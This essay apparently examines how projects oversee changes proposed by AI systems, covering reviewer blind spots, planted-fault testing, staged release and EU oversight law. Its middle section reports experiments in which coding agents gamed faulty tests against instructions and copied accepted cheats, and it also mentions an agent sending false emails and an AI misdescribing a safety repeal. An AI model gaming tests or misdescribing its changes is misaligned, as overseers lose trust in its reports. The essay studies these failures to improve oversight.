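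A second AI reviewer helps less when it shares the first one's blind spots. Suppose the first misses 20 of 100 faults. If the second independently catches 80% of faults, four remain. If it catches only 30% of the faults the first missed, 14 remain. Using a model from a different AI developer should help, but a test that runs the code, for example by uploading a huge file, is more independent than any second review.

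The filter also changes the human reviewer's job. The remaining faults are rarer and harder to see, and the reviewer may assume that the machine has already found everything. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and others of over a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and tended to occur where the AI was better than the people.

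A sensible response is to let either the person or the AI reviewer block a change, and to require a second person's agreement to override a block. This detects at least as many problems as the AI reviewer would alone, unless people override its correct objections. But it also adds false alarms, which can make a project unworkable if the AI reviewer objects too readily.

### Agents copy what a project accepts

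A faulty change can do further harm if other agents learn from it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could report the test or submit correct code that failed it. They could also cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

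When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw a cheating submission marked "accepted", 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Removing the word "accepted" reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents may therefore still copy a bad change after their project reverses it.

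Vaid also added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. That figure is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because 33% of agents in an earlier team experiment had cheated before seeing anyone's work. The experiments that showed agents the same cheat with different labels are more convincing, because most agents copied it even when it was labeled "rejected".

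Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before the cheat was accepted. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning. The number was 12 after one warning and two after a second.

The models differed too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a project shouldn't assume that any one company's agents will avoid copying them.

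In most of the experiments, the researcher planted the first cheat. Every task also had a test that honest work couldn't pass, which is unusual. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case without a planted cheat, in which a team of 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs. The system put every submission that passed the automatic grader in a library for all the agents to study.

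Approval by silence could make this worse because it marks unread work as accepted. When maintainers find a shortcut in the project's code, they should remove it, tell their agents why, and keep rejected versions out of the material the agents read.

### Planting faults to measure detection

A project can track its detection rate by regularly mixing faulty changes with real ones and counting both the faulty changes that reviewers stop and the false alarms they raise.

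A useful estimate of how often reviewers stop faults requires many faults. If reviewers stop 8 of 20, the rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. If they stop 40 of 100, the interval narrows to about 31% to 50%.

The detection rate can also be used to estimate roughly how many real faults escaped, which software engineers call error seeding. If reviewers catch 12 real faults and 40% of the planted ones over three months, there were probably about 30 real faults, and about 18 got through. This estimate is too low if the planted faults are easier to see than the real ones.

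Airports have long done this with threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the machine then shows whether it was fictional. It also alerts her if she misses a fictional one.

In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) studied how far such results can measure one person's performance. They recommended pooling results to get a large enough sample, using a large and representative library of threats, and allowing for each image's difficulty. The same applies to code. Reviewers would soon recognise a stock of ten faults, and a missing check is harder to find in 900 changed lines than in nine.

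Planting can also improve detection by making faults less rare, in which case the measured rate applies only while the planting continues.

Planting faults for reviewers to find is riskier than adding fictional guns to X-ray images, because a fault that reviewers miss can end up in the product. People may also object to the deception. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to Linux maintainers without telling them about the experiment. The researchers said they had made sure that nobody merged the flaws. When a dispute over the experiment became public in 2021, Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting the university's patches, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

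A safer scheme would work like this:

1. Reviewers agree in advance that some changes will contain planted faults, without knowing which.
2. One person keeps the list, and software refuses to merge anything on it.
3. When a reviewer approves the change, or the objection window closes, the software reveals the fault instead of merging it.
4. The project deletes the planted code so that neither people nor agents copy it later.

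Planting changes is a good way to measure any of the other designs, although the evidence for doing it continuously comes from airports, not software projects. If 2% of the changes reviewers read are planted, they spend about 2% of their reading time on code that nobody will use.

### Releasing in stages with automatic reversal

Staged release limits the harm from faults that reviewers missed. A new version goes to perhaps 1% of users first, while software compares its crashes, errors and delays with those of the old version. If the new version's numbers rise past a set level, the software restores the old version without waiting for a person.

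The first group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a fault crashes one upload in 10,000, a group with 2,000 uploads has only an 18% chance of at least one crash. With 20,000 uploads, the chance is 86%.

Some faults produce no signal until something triggers them. The missing file-size check would cause no errors until somebody uploaded a huge file, and a security hole looks normal until an attacker uses it. Restoring the old version also can't reverse every effect. Boonstra describes an agent that clicked a button it had just created and sent 50 colleagues false emails that no software could unsend. Automatically reversing a security fix reopens the hole, so the system should alert a person at the same moment.

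CrowdStrike's 2024 outage shows what can happen without a staged rollout, though it is a single case. The rest of the argument for staging is simple arithmetic. Staging works even if nobody paid attention during review, so it supports approval by silence better than most precautions do, but only for faults that the software can measure.

### What European law requires

Two European laws require human oversight of some AI systems. They don't cover ordinary code review, but they could apply to software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

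The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as tools that sift job applications. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a veto could be enough if people can use it effectively.

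The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so silence can't count as approval. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

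Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes European guidelines under which an organisation can't avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies a machine's results without actually influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated.

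Article 22 of the GDPR could still change, because the European Commission has proposed revisions to the regulation. An early draft by the member states left out the proposal to weaken the article, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed on their position in October 2026 and would then enter negotiations.

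### Does an unused veto count as human oversight?

Approval by silence counts as human oversight only if the person examined the cases and could have changed the result. Suppose an AI system refuses 100 loan applications a day, and a bank employee has until five o'clock to stop any refusal. If she reads each file, has authority to overrule the system and agrees with every refusal, she has overseen the decisions. If she opens none of the files, there has been no human oversight. The bank's records show no vetoes in either case.

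The law supports the same conclusion, although it isn't settled. The guidelines that AEPD quotes require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. AEPD adds that the reviewer needs enough time and must be able to step in before the decision takes effect. It gives the example of someone who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which means reading 21 pages a minute. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

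Required approvals have to pass the same test as approval by silence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that accepting an output mainly because a machine produced it is equivalent to automating the decision. This applies whether the reviewer clicks "approve" or stays silent. The EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it ran on its own.

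An organisation that relies on a veto should keep evidence that reviewers could and did use their judgement. A log of which files they opened would help, but a measured detection rate would be better evidence.

### Can oversight rules make flawed systems look safe?

Ben Green, whom Wilson and colleagues quote, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that policies requiring human oversight assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence doesn't support. He says the policies nevertheless make a flawed algorithm appear acceptable, so agencies can adopt it and avoid responsibility for the harm because a person was supposed to catch the mistakes.

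EDPS describes a partly comparable British case. In 2020 the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes Green's proposal to replace reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify and evaluate a system, and the public or its representatives would then have to review and approve it.

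One reply is that European regulators have closed part of the loophole. In draft guidelines quoted by Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Commission writes that a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person takes part in the decisions, so a company can't escape the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft instead treats oversight as a condition of compliance. But Wilson and colleagues point out that the GDPR still protects people only from "solely" automated decisions, so adding a person can remove that protection.

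Another reply is that oversight fails because of poor design, which organisations can fix. The EDPS takes this view and asks for clear authority, adequate time and suitable interfaces. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act requires AI providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but does not adequately address how design and context cause it.

Green's alternative also depends on people who may approve things without reading them. Parliaments rarely reject the detailed rules that ministers send them, and a legislature that had to approve hundreds of algorithms might rarely reject those either.

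Green is right that having a reviewer is no evidence that a system is safe. But that doesn't mean organisations should remove the reviewer, since even one who catches only 15% of faults still prevents some harm. A better rule would require an organisation to measure the reviewer's detection rate first, and to approve the system only if it would be acceptable even with the faults the reviewer misses.

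### Matching the rule to the change

The table applies these designs to typical proposals. The more harm a change could do and the harder it is to reverse, the stronger the case for requiring sign-off. Urgency favours approval by silence if the change is easy to undo.

| Proposal from an AI system | Harm if wrong | Ease of undoing | Urgency | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: correct a spelling mistake in the documentation | Low | Easy | Low | Silence, 72 hours |
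| Code: fix a display bug | Low to moderate | Easy | Low | Silence with a named reviewer, an AI check and staged release |
| Code: change uploads, logins or payments | High | Partial | Low | Sign-off by a named reviewer who writes her expectation first, then staged release |
| Code: delete stored data | High | Hard | Low | Sign-off by two people after testing a backup |
| Policy: correct an office address | Low | Easy | Low | Silence, with a named official confirming that nobody objected |
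| Policy: repeal a safety requirement | High | Slow | Low | Sign-off after asking the people affected |
| Safety fix: switch off a feature under attack | Low to moderate | Easy | Very high | Silence, ten minutes, with an alert to the person on call |
| Safety fix: patch a serious flaw | High | Partial | High | Sign-off by the person on call within hours, then staged release |
| Safety fix: make a monitor report less | High | Easy, but the fault may stay hidden | Low | Sign-off by two people, with a second monitor running |

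The upload fix that removed the size check belongs in the third row. An AI reviewer from another developer finds nothing wrong with the change. The named maintainer has written that the size limit must still hold, so she uploads a huge file to a test copy. The program accepts the file, and she sends the change back. Her review takes half an hour, and the old bug remains for a few more days, which does little harm.

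In a policy example, an AI system proposes repealing annual tests for carbon monoxide alarms and describes the repeal as removing duplicate text. Before reading that description, a named official compares the law with the regulation and notes that only the regulation mentions testing. The agency then asks tenants' groups and fire services directly, and waits for their answers. If the repeal turns out to be justified, landlords will have paid for a few more months of tests, which is a small harm compared with the danger of untested alarms.

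In the third case, a monitoring agent detects an attack through the upload page at two in the morning. It proposes switching off uploads immediately and installing a patch it has written. Suppose the attack does $2,000 of damage an hour and approval at that time of night takes three hours, so waiting would cost $6,000. Switching off uploads by mistake would cost $300 an hour, or $900 before someone noticed. If the agent is wrong one time in five, the expected cost of a mistake is $180. By the cost-of-delay rule, uploads should go off after ten minutes unless the maintainer on call objects. The patch can wait until she has tested it, because attackers can't use the hole while uploads are off.
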